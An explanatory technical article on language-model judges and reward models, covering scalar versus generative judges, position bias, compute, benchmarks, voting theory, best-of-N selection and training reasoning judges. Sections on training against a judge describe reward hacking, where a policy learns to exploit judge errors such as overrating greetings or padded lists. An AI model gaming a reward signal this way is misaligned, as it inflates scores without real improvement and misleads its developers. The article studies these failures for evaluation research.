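# Generative reward models and language-model judges: what size, reasoning and repeated sampling add

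## How a language model judges answers, and three ways to spend more compute on it

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares the answers of other language models. People can do this too, but they are slow and expensive. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists three uses for judges: ranking models against each other, picking the best of several answers to one prompt, and supplying the reward in training. Ranking models this way became popular in 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 agreed with human raters on chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. Picking the best answer is called best-of-N, where a model generates N answers and keeps the one the judge rates highest. In training, the reward is a number that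 the learning algorithm tries to increase, so the model gradually shifts towards whatever answers the judge scores highly. The policy is the model whose answers the judge rates.

A developer can try to reduce a judge's mistakes by using a bigger judge, by having it reason in writing before the verdict, or by asking it several times and taking a vote. All of these use more compute, but it is much less clear that they bring the same benefit in all three jobs. A judge can become more accurate on a fixed set of test answers and still fail later, because the policy has grown stronger than the models that wrote the test answers, or because the policy has trained against that judge and learned what it overrates.

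### What a judge outputs

Suppose a prompt asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and the trip takes 95 minutes. Answer A is just "16:15", which is correct. Answer B opens with a friendly greeting, incorrectly explains that 95 minutes is an hour and 25 minutes, and concludes "16:05".

A scalar reward model reads the prompt with one answer and outputs a single number, with no text at all. To build one, developers take a language model, swap its final layer for one that yields a single value, and train it on pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, give the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which turns two scores into a probability:

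P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

If the model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the formula puts the chance that A is the better answer at 69%. Training minimises log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), which is 0.37 if A is the chosen answer and 1.17 if B is. Both the probability and the training loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, not on either score by itself.

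Some judges write a critique before producing the number. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this design semi-scalar. For answer B, the critique might note that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, and the scoring layer could then use that sentence.

A generative reward model has no scoring layer. It writes its verdict as ordinary text, such as "A: 9, B: 3" or "A is better", and a small program extracts the result. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes a variant that uses the probability the model assigns to a word like "yes" as the score. A direct judge outputs only the verdict, while a reasoning judge writes a chain of thought first. An early test by Zheng and colleagues hinted that this difference matters for problems like the train one. They had GPT-4 judge answers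 to ten math questions, with the answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, in 6 when the prompt had it reason first, and in 3 when it also had a reference solution. Ten questions provide only anecdotal evidence, but GPT-4 could solve at least one of the problems it misjudged, which suggests that the answers it was shown had misled it.

Reward models and prompted judges developed in separate literatures, but Tan and colleagues see the two converging, and "judge" here refers to both. Pan and colleagues criticize scalar judges because the number they output is opaque and because scoring differs from the next-word prediction that the underlying model learned. They also say that generative judges cope better with unfamiliar data. Benchmark results are more mixed. In the results published in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025),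 a scalar model with 8 billion parameters averaged 84.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5%, both prompted as generative judges. On the math questions alone, Gemini scored 89.8% and the scalar model scored 77.6%.

### One answer at a time, or two side by side

A judge can score each answer separately (pointwise) or pick the better of two (pairwise). Zheng and colleagues pointed out early on that pairwise judging catches small differences that separate scores miss, and that absolute scores tend to shift more when the judge model changes. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, so 16 answers need only 16 pointwise scores, while comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. Pairwise judging also offers no obvious way to rate a single answer.

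Showing a judge two answers in one prompt also creates position bias, where the order of the answers changes the verdict. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed the two similar answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the swap in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2%, and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%, mostly because it picked whichever answer came first. Those models are long obsolete, and near-identical answers make a harsh test, so the figures are only of historical interest. The remedy still applies. It is to run both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree, which doubles the number of judgments. Pointwise scoring can have the same problem. Liu and colleagues' judge scores each answer separately but can be given several in the same prompt, so they shuffle the order before each sample.

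### What a judgment costs

A language-model judge can use more compute by having more parameters, writing more tokens (word fragments) per judgment, or sampling more judgments of the same answers. Sampling helps only if the judgments differ. A scalar reward model returns the same number every time, as Liu and colleagues point out, so voting cannot improve its result. A generative judge that samples its words at random writes a different critique on each run, and voting combines the verdicts by majority or by adding up the scores.

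A rule of thumb puts all three on one scale:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens written × judgments sampled

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token. "Active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network.

Suppose a judge with 8 billion parameters writes 500 tokens per judgment and runs 32 times. That uses 256 trillion operations. A judge with 70 billion parameters that writes 500 tokens once uses 70 trillion, so the small judge's 32 votes take 3.7 times as much compute. The two judges would use the same compute at about nine votes, or between two and three if the large judge is a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion active parameters.

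The formula leaves out the compute spent on reading, which can change the result. Each token of the prompt and the answers takes about as much compute to process as a token of output. With an input of 1,500 tokens, the large judge spends 210 trillion operations on reading, for a total of 280 trillion. If the small judge reads the input once and reuses the stored result for all 32 samples, it spends 24 trillion on reading, and its total is also 280 trillion. But if the answers are shuffled before each sample, most of the stored result becomes useless, and the small judge again needs about 3.7 times as much compute as the large one. For a scalar reward model, reading accounts for nearly all the compute.

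The formula also leaves out factors that are harder to quantify. Attention, the part of the network that relates each token to earlier ones, takes more compute per token as texts get longer. Hardware often takes longer to fetch parameters from memory than to multiply them, which makes it more efficient to generate many samples in one batch. Thirty-two short judgments can run in parallel, while a long chain of thought has to be generated one token at a time. The formula also excludes the compute used to train the judge.

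### Measuring a judge

Static accuracy, the judge's agreement with reference labels on a fixed set of answers, takes the least compute to measure. Besides the three benchmarks above, two others that come up often are Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), and the benchmark from *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). The JudgeBench row includes a later batch of pairs listed in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

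| Benchmark | Built by | Contents | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Lambert and colleagues | 2,985 prompts with a better and a worse answer: 358 chat, 456 hard chat, 740 safety, 1,431 math and code | Existing test sets, with human checks |
| RewardBench 2 | Malik and colleagues | 1,865 prompts, mostly with one right answer among four: factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, focus, and "ties" with several right answers | Varies by domain: programs, majority votes, model judges, people |
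| JudgeBench | Tan and colleagues | 350 pairs from GPT-4o (154 knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 math, 42 coding), plus 270 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Answer keys and code tests |
| PPE | Frick and colleagues | Preference: 16,038 pairs from 20 models. Correctness: 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each | Users' votes; automatic checks |
| RMB | Zhou and colleagues | Over 18,000 pairs in 49 scenarios of helpfulness and harmlessness, plus lists with one winner and several losers | Scores from GPT-4 Turbo |

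Scores from different rows aren't directly comparable, because random guessing scores 50% on RewardBench and 25% on most of RewardBench 2. On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues run every pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as errors, so a judge that guessed independently in each order would score 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero.

The labels are also imperfect. Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling on older preference sets at 60 to 70%, because human annotators disagree. The best judge in Frick and colleagues' tests matched 68.6% of the human votes in PPE, and nobody knows how many of the rest any judge could match. Zhou and colleagues found that people agreed with a sample of GPT-4's labels 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. GPT-4o topped their leaderboard, and some of its lead may come from its similarity to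 GPT-4. Answer keys are more reliable, but not every question has one. All five sets also consist of answers from models of 2025 or earlier, so a high score is little evidence of how well a judge would handle answers from a stronger policy.

Some studies report agreement statistics that correct for chance, usually Cohen's kappa. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If a judge and a human rater each pass 70% of answers and agree on 80% of them, chance alone would produce 58% agreement, and kappa is 0.52. Other studies correlate the judge's ranking of whole models with the human ranking. This correlation can be high even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

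The most direct test of a judge is to train a policy on it and measure how good the policy gets, but this is expensive and few groups do it at any scale. Frick and colleagues had nine reward models each pick preferred and rejected answers from the same pool. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each model's picks with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a reinforcement-learning loop. Users of Chatbot Arena, a site for blind comparisons between models, cast 12,190 votes on the results. The policy trained on picks from Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest judge, scored 1172, against 1178 for the untrained starting model, a gap well within the margin of error. The policy trained on picks from Athene-RM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter judge, scored 1209. Of the metrics they tried, a judge's accuracy on human votes best predicted its policy's score,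 while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with it. These correlations are weak evidence because they rest on only nine judges, all already near the top of RewardBench, and DPO doesn't have the policy generate new answers for the judge to score during training. Still, the results suggest that neither a judge's size nor its leaderboard rank guarantees a better policy.

Malik and colleagues found a clearer difference between using reward models to select answers and using them to train policies. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 selection. When the researchers trained policies on 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the scores were only useful for ruling out the worst reward models. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies,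 and high-scoring ones often failed to help when they came from a different base model than the policy.

### Training against a judge

Many recent experiments replace PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy samples a group of outputs, and each output gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the words of above-average outputs more likely and those of below-average outputs less likely. With four outputs and rewards of 1, −1, −1 and −1, the average is −0.5, and the adjusted values are about 1.73 for the good output and −0.58 for each of the others. GRPO uses the group average in place of the second network that PPO needs to estimate the expected reward. If the judge gives every output in a group the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group,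 even if the score is accurate. GRPO can also train the judge itself. Liu and colleagues give their judge a reward of 1 when its scores put the right answer on top and −1 when they don't.

Under either algorithm, a policy will learn to exploit its judge's errors if it can. In reward hacking, the policy's score from its training judge rises while its real quality stalls or falls. For example, if the judge overrated answer B because of its friendly greeting, the policy would learn to put a greeting in every answer. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues built a crude exploit by hand, padding 23 answers with reworded copies of their own lists. This fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 91.3% of the time each and GPT-4 only 8.7% of the time, so the stronger judge was much less vulnerable to that exploit. However, a policy may still find others during training that nobody thought to test.

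To measure this, researchers need a stand-in for real quality that they can query millions of times. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the design that most later work copies. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model or reference judge, as true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller scalar judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised policies against the smaller judges while tracking the reference judge's score.

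That score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting values. The curve follows d(α − βd) for best-of-N, peaking at d = α/(2β), and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the training judge, and larger judges gave better reference scores overall. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two judges with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size, which would support the use of static tests.

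The result for stronger policies was mildly reassuring. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the judge than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it did not exploit the judge more, and both peaked at nearly the same divergence. The experiment covered only two policy sizes, GPT-3-era models and scalar judges. Its design also counts an answer as a real improvement if it fools both the judge and the reference judge.

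Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter reference judge and, for training, judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In their account, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from and K is the divergence allowed to the policy. More data therefore improves robustness very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the attainable gain by about 41%. Their proof assumes that the judge learns about quality only from those M comparisons. A large pretrained model that judges by prompt also draws on what it learned in pretraining, so the limit does not directly apply to it.

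## Theory: what voting and selection can gain from an imperfect judge

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each juror is right more often than not, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. The same arithmetic applies to a language model that judges one pair of answers several times.

### The majority-vote formula

Suppose each judgment picks the better answer with probability p, independently of the others, and the number of judgments k is odd, so there are no ties. The chance that j particular judgments are right and the other k − j are wrong is p^j (1 − p)^(k − j). There are C(k, j) ways to choose which j are right. The majority is right whenever j is more than half of k, so its accuracy is

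P(k) = sum over all j > k/2 of C(k, j) p^j (1 − p)^(k − j)

Suppose each judgment is correct with probability p = 0.7. With three judgments, all three are correct with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is correct with probability 0.784. With five judgments, the probabilities of five, four and three being correct are 0.168, 0.360 and 0.309, which add up to 0.837. With 25 judgments, the majority is correct 98.3% of the time.

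Two extra judgments can only change the outcome if the vote was as close as possible, with one side ahead by a single vote, and both newcomers side with the minority. Going from 2m − 1 to 2m + 1 judgments therefore changes the accuracy by

(2p − 1) × C(2m − 1, m) × [p(1 − p)]^m

The sign depends only on the first factor, so every extra pair of judgments helps if p is above one half and hurts if p is below it.

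### When the errors belong to the item

The formula uses a single p for every item, but a judge's chance of being right varies from item to item. A judge that overrates friendly greetings will probably overrate the same greeting on the next run. Repeated samples are still independent draws for any one pair of answers, but across a whole test their errors concentrate on the same items.

Suppose a judge is right with probability 0.9 on 60% of items and 0.4 on the other 40%. A single judgment is right 70% of the time (0.54 + 0.16), so a test with one judgment per item can't distinguish this judge from one that is right with probability 0.7 on every item. Majority voting over a few judgments per item can.

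| Judgments per item | p = 0.7 on every item | p = 0.9 on 60% of items, 0.4 on 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 72.2% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 69.8% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 66.2% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 60% |

On the easy items, three votes bring accuracy to 97%, so more votes can add little. On the hard items, accuracy falls from 40% with one vote to 32% with five and 15% with 25. By eleven votes, the majority is less accurate over all items than a single judgment. As the number of votes grows, overall accuracy approaches the share of items on which a single judgment is right more than half the time, here 60%.

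Voting removes the random errors in a judge's verdicts but makes its systematic errors more consistent. How much it helps depends on how the errors are spread across items, which can't be determined from average accuracy alone. For example, if a judge is always right on 70% of items and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy stays at 70% with voting.

Voting can remove some noise from real judges' verdicts, but not on every item. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge's probability for each verdict fell between 0.2 and 0.8 on 43% of pairs. On the remaining 57%, one verdict comes up at least 80% of the time, so a vote would mostly confirm it, whether or not it is correct.

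Some papers summarise the problem with a correlation. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, gives the variance of a panel's average error as

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

where ε is the error rate of each judgment and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two judgments. With ρ = 0 the variance shrinks towards zero as k grows. With any positive ρ it stops at ρε(1 − ε), as if there were only 1/ρ independent votes. In the mixed example ρ is about 0.29, so an unlimited number of votes is worth 3.5 independent ones by this measure. Even that is too kind. Three independent votes at p = 0.7 would be right 78.4% of the time, and the actual limit is 60%, because the correlation doesn't record that the judge is usually wrong on the hard items.

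Using different prompts or models can make the errors less alike, but often not by much. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) had one model classify speakers at city council meetings in three ways, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. The majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, one point above the best classifier, but would have been right 94.3% of the time if the errors had been independent. Panels of different models can have the same problem, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests.

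Liu and colleagues use a more targeted fix, shuffling the order of the answers before each sample. Position bias produces the same mistake every time if the order is fixed, but a random order turns it into noise that voting can remove. This only works for biases that somebody knows about and can randomise.

### Selecting from k answers

Best-of-N samples more answers from the policy, not more judgments from the judge. This makes the judge's systematic errors more dangerous, because a larger pool is more likely to include an answer that the judge badly overrates. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a model of this process simple enough to solve by hand. In their model, k is the number of answers, not judgments, and the judge scores each answer once, with no randomness, like a scalar reward model.

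Answers in the model are numbers. The right answer to a question is μ_T, a weighted sum of the question's features. The policy estimates the weights from noisy examples by Bayesian linear regression, a method that produces a range of plausible answers, here a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The judge has its own target, μ_R, and gives an answer y the score r = −(y − μ_R)². The system then draws k answers and selects answer i with probability

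exp(r_i / T) / [exp(r_1 / T) + … + exp(r_k / T)]

The temperature T sets how much the scores affect which answer is selected. Near zero, the top-scoring answer is always selected, which is best-of-N. At a very high temperature, the choice is almost random. The error is the expected squared distance between the selected answer and μ_T.

Suppose the right answer is 95 and the policy's answers scatter around 95 with a standard deviation of 10. A single answer then has an expected squared error of 100. If the judge's target is also 95, the top-scoring answer keeps getting closer to 95 as the number of sampled answers, k, grows.

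If the judge's target moves to 105, selecting the closer of two answers still lowers the error, to about 77, because it tends to reject answers that are far too low. The error rises to about 79 with three answers and about 95 with ten, so the best k is two. With unlimited answers the error returns to 100, because the judge can always select an answer at 105. If the target were 110, the error with unlimited answers would be 225, far worse than having no judge.

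The best k is finite in this example because the judge is flawed but still useful. At small k, selection removes answers that are bad by anyone's standard. At larger k, the remaining differences are small, and the judge's preference for its own target outweighs them. If the policy's answers centre on the truth, Halder and Pehlevan's formula for large k implies that the error eventually rises whenever the judge's target is off by more than about 0.71 standard deviations. If the target is off by less, the error falls towards a floor of (μ_R − μ_T)².

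Halder and Pehlevan also derive an approximation for high temperatures that doesn't require numerical answers. For any loss ℓ (how bad an answer really is) and any score r with average r̄,

error ≈ average loss + (1 − 1/k) × Cov(ℓ, r) / T + (1 − 1/k)(1 − 2/k) × Cov(ℓ, (r − r̄)²) / (2T²)

Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to be high where the other is low. If better answers tend to get higher scores, the term with Cov(ℓ, r) is negative and selection helps, more so as k grows. The term with (r − r̄)² is zero when k is one or two and grows in size after that. It is positive when bad answers tend to get scores far from the average in either direction. This term is positive for good judges too, since terrible answers get very low scores, but it is too small to reverse the trend in the range where the approximation holds. With a poor judge it can exceed the gain from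 the first term, and then there is a best k.

The harmful term is divided by T² and the helpful term by T, so lowering the temperature increases the harm faster than the benefit. An imperfect judge therefore has a best temperature as well as a best k, and in the model the best temperature falls as the judge improves. A developer with a mediocre judge may get better results by choosing with some randomness among the high-scoring candidates than by always taking the top one.

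The model also implies that when T is above zero, the best judge is slightly inaccurate. Selection is then soft, so the policy's bias pulls the result away from the truth. A judge whose target lies slightly beyond the truth, on the side opposite to the policy's bias, cancels part of that pull. Such a judge would have to be tuned to one policy, because a policy with a different bias would need a different judge.

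### How fast selection can improve answers

The most optimistic result in the paper is that the error shrinks as 1/k², so doubling the number of answers removes three quarters of it. This requires the judge's target to equal the truth exactly, T to be near zero, and k to be large. The reason is easy to see. If f is the density of the policy's answers near the truth, the chance that none of k answers falls within a distance u of it is roughly exp(−2fku). The closest answer is then typically about 1/(fk) away, and its expected squared distance is 1/(2f²k²). For the bell curve this comes to

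error ≈ (π s² / k²) × exp((m − μ_T)² / s²)

The exponential factor is large when the policy is biased, because few of its answers are near the truth. If the density of its answers falls to zero at the truth, in proportion to distance^β from it, the error shrinks only as k^(−2/(1 + β)).

Where the 1/k² law holds, drawing more answers can reduce the error much faster than training on more data. This advantage shrinks as the task gets noisier. It also depends on a perfect judge, which is unavailable for most tasks.

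Halder and Pehlevan checked the predictions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They sampled solutions from several small models and scored them with two judges: Mistral-7B-Instruct, prompted to give a score from 0 to 10, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. With the Qwen judge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 77% to 87%, and its error fell almost steadily as k increased. With the Mistral judge, its accuracy rose by only about one point, and its error was lowest at a finite k and an intermediate temperature. Both judges have 7 billion parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference.

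The quality of Mistral's scores also depended on the prompt. One solution reached the correct answer of 18, but its working included the false equation 9 × 2 = 20. Mistral gave it 0 with a short prompt and 5 with a more detailed one.

The error decayed far more slowly than the ideal 1/k². In their conference slides, Halder and Pehlevan report exponents of 0.187 for Llama-3-8B and 0.063 for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which means that doubling the number of answers cuts the error by about 12% and 4% respectively. They account for the slow decay with β values of roughly 10 and 31, but β is a free parameter that could fit almost any slow power law. Math answers are also either right or wrong, rather than a certain distance from the truth. The experiments support the qualitative claim that a weak judge has a best k, but they are poor evidence for the mechanism behind the exponents,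 and Halder and Pehlevan themselves describe the experiments as qualitative.

### Grading a model that is better than the judge

In the selection model, a judge is good or bad compared with the truth. For measuring a new model, how the judge compares with the model it grades matters more. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied how many ground-truth labels a judge can save when the evaluated model is at least as good as the judge.

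Taking a judge's verdicts at face value can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Two stronger models get all of those right and some others too, for totals of 85% and 95%. The judge marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. Each model matches the judge on that 80% and on every question the model gets wrong, since the judge also gets those wrong and each question has only one wrong answer. The judge therefore gives the weaker model 95% and the stronger one 85%.

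Real data is less extreme, but Dorner and colleagues found something similar on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Labels from Llama-3-70B, which is 79% accurate on the test, scrambled the ranking of the top ten models. An artificial judge that was right only 60% of the time, but erred at random, kept the ranking almost intact. Like voting, averaging over thousands of questions removes random errors but leaves systematic ones. Even if a judge agrees with the truth 85% of the time on every model, without knowing more about its errors we can trust it to rank only models whose real scores differ by more than 30 points.

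A developer can correct the bias with a small number of true labels. Prediction-powered inference does this by adding two averages:

estimate = judge's average score on N answers + average of (true score − judge's score) on n labelled answers

The second average measures the judge's bias on this model and cancels it. The number of labels this saves depends on ρ, here the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores. With the best weighting and an unlimited supply of judge scores, n labels give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) labels without the judge. Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér-Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to prove that no other unbiased method does better.

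The paper's main theorem limits ρ. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are correct, and A the share that the judge grades correctly. If A is at least one half and no higher than b, then ρ² is at most one half, so n labels combined with the judge's verdicts are at most as informative as 2n labels alone.

The shortest version of the proof replaces each verdict with R, the true share of correct answers among those that got that verdict. The average of R(1 − R) is the variance in the true scores that the verdicts leave unexplained. Dorner and colleagues show that if A is no higher than b, this average is at least (1 − b)/2. The total variance of the true scores is b(1 − b), so the unexplained share is at least 1/(2b), which is never below one half. The labels are therefore worth at most 2b × n.

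Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. The most useful judge that the assumption allows catches all 100 wrong answers but also fails 100 right ones, so it agrees with the truth 90% of the time. Every answer it passes is right, but only half of the answers it fails are wrong, so the failed answers are the ones that need labels. With this judge, 100 labels are as useful as 180 labels without it. The judge is less useful in the yes-or-no example, where the models were right wherever the judge was right. There, 100 labels with the judge would be as useful as at most 112.5 without it.

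A better judge raises the limit on how many labels can be saved. If the judge makes at least ε times as many errors as the model, with ε no greater than 1, its verdicts can make a set of labels worth at most 2/ε times as many. A judge that errs on 5% of answers could therefore reduce the labels needed by up to a factor of eight when it grades a model that errs on 20%. Once a new model also errs on only 5%, the limit falls to a factor of two, even if the judge's accuracy on a fixed test hasn't changed. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help, because the bound already assumes an unlimited supply. Voting helps only if it makes the judge more accurate than the model, which it can't do if most of the judge's errors are systematic.

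The theorem assumes right-or-wrong scores, questions sampled at random, and an estimator that ignores what each question is about. It also assumes that judging is about as hard as answering, which seems wrong for tasks where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. In head-to-head comparisons, b is a win rate, and a win rate below the judge's agreement doesn't mean the model is weaker than the judge. The theorem is about estimating a model's average score, and its factor of two doesn't apply to a judge that picks answers or supplies a reward, which only has to order answers to the same prompt.

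In practice the savings were often smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU the factor stayed below two for every pairing except strong judges grading Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, though Llama-3.1-405B still saved less than a factor of two on Claude 3.5, the stronger model. Splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects didn't change much. GPT-4 never passed a factor of two when judging Claude, and Claude passed it in six subjects when judging GPT-4. These models are old, but the bound depends only on how the judge compares with the model it judges, so it should also apply to current ones.

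*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) looks for gains by building the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. If those rates were known exactly, the judge's verdicts alone would be enough to recover a model's score, and the factor-of-two limit would not apply. But the rates can differ between models, so someone has to label a new model's answers to measure them.

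## Benchmark experiments: training judges to write a critique or reason before scoring

Voting can't correct a mistake that a judge makes on almost every run, but writing before the verdict might, because the judge can use the text to work through steps it would otherwise skip. In the train example, a judge that first adds 95 minutes to 14:40 is less likely to accept 16:05. Judges can be prompted to do this, but from 2024 several groups also trained them to do it. They tested these judges mostly on preference benchmarks, where the answers stay fixed and only the judge changes.

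### Three methods from 2024

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained semi-scalar judges, which write a critique of each answer before the scoring layer rates it. They first trained a Llama-3 model to imitate critiques by the much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. The Llama-3 model then wrote its own critiques of all the training answers, and these replaced the larger model's. Finally, they trained it on the Bradley-Terry loss for its scores together with a next-word loss on the critiques that preserved its ability to write them.

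On RewardBench, the critique-writing judges averaged 4.65 points more than scalar judges trained on the same pairs at 8 billion parameters, and 5.84 points more at 70 billion. Writing critiques may not explain the whole gain, because the critique-writing judges also learned from the 405B model's explanations, while the scalar judges learned only which answer in each pair was better. The 405B model had also picked the better answers for the training set, and it decided which answers won in a best-of-16 test. In that test, critiques raised the win rate of the selected answers by 1.84 points with the 8B judge and 0.89 points with the 70B judge.

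Ankner and colleagues replaced the 405B model's critiques with the judge's own before training the scoring layer. When they skipped this step, average accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the 8B judge and 3.03 for the 70B judge. The 8B judge lost more accuracy than it had gained from writing critiques. The scoring layer had probably been fitted to better critiques than the judge could write.

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) removed the scoring layer. Their judge reads a problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". In the reasoning version, the judge checks the solution step by step before answering. One test solution gave $8 instead of $16 as the price of a bundle of two discounted streaming services, an error that came from overlooking the word "each". A scalar verifier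 scored this solution 0.999 out of 1, while the reasoning judge's average score over 32 checks was 0.0015.

The judge learned to write these checks from examples by Gemini 1.0 Pro. A careless check still has an even chance of reaching the right verdict, so Zhang and colleagues showed Gemini a correct solution while it wrote, then discarded every check with a wrong verdict. They also trained the judge to solve problems, which improved its checking on every task.

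Some of the large gains reported in the abstract include the benefit of having any judge at all. On MMLU's abstract algebra questions, for example, the score rose from 37.9% with a single answer to 53.5% when the judge chose the best of 32. A scalar verifier reached 50.0% on the same questions, so reasoning and voting together added 3.5 points. In the other three math subjects, they added between 0.5 and 3.1 points. All these judges were trained only on grade-school math, and the gap over the scalar verifier was widest on the harder subjects.

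Zhang and colleagues also tested a direct version that answers "Yes" or "No" without reasoning. It did about as well as the scalar verifier, or slightly better, so replacing the scoring layer with a one-word answer made little difference by itself.

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained a reasoning judge without a stronger teacher. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compare pairs of answers, write out its reasoning and give a verdict, then sorted the outputs by whether the verdict matched the label. Training the model to imitate only the correct outputs did not improve the judge. It scored 67.4% on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a large set of general instructions, compared with 67.75% before training. Training with DPO, using correct outputs as the preferred text and incorrect outputs as the rejected text, raised the score to 73.9%.

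Scalar and direct judges trained on the same pairs both scored 73 to 74%. Reasoning made a bigger difference when the test data was unlike the training data. Mahan and colleagues trained another set of judges on UltraInteract, a set of math, code and logic problems, and tested them on held-out pairs and the reasoning part of RewardBench. On the held-out pairs, the scalar judge scored about 94% and the reasoning judge 90.2%. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 87.2%, the direct judge 70.8%, and the scalar judge below chance.

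This is the most encouraging 2024 result on whether a judge can stay useful as the policy it scores changes, because a changing policy also produces answers unlike the judge's training data. But the evidence comes from one 8B model, and it covers a move from one dataset to another, not a policy that is learning to exploit the judge. Mahan and colleagues left reward hacking to later work.

The generative judges' scores also include the effect of voting, because each is a majority vote over 32 samples. Among the judges trained on UltraFeedback, the reasoning judge scored 81.9% on RewardBench and the direct judge scored 78.9%. Voting added 3.8 points there, so a single sample of reasoning might not have beaten the direct judge. The 16-point gap after training on UltraInteract is too large for voting to explain.

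Mahan and colleagues, like Ankner and colleagues, had trouble training a judge on text written by another model. A judge trained only to imitate GPT-4's reasoning scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, below the untrained model on both. When GPT-4 supplied the reasoning for only the first round and the judge then trained on its own, the scores rose to 71.7% and 78.3%.

### Rewarding the right verdict

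In 2025, several groups switched to reinforcement learning. They let the judge write its reasoning in any form and rewarded it when its verdict was right. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the clearest training procedures.

The method starts with 22,000 pairs of answers and no human labels. The prompts for 17,000 pairs come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. A model produces the worse answer by rewriting the prompt into a slightly different request and answering that instead, so the answer may read well but miss what the user wanted. The other 5,000 pairs use competition math problems, and the worse answer is a sampled solution with the wrong result.

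The judge sees the user's prompt, both answers and an instruction to think before it decides. GRPO then compares several of its outputs, giving each a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, regardless of the reasoning. During training, the reasoning settles at around 500 tokens in most pairwise versions. The judges also learn to list criteria, write their own reference answer and recheck the two answers against it.

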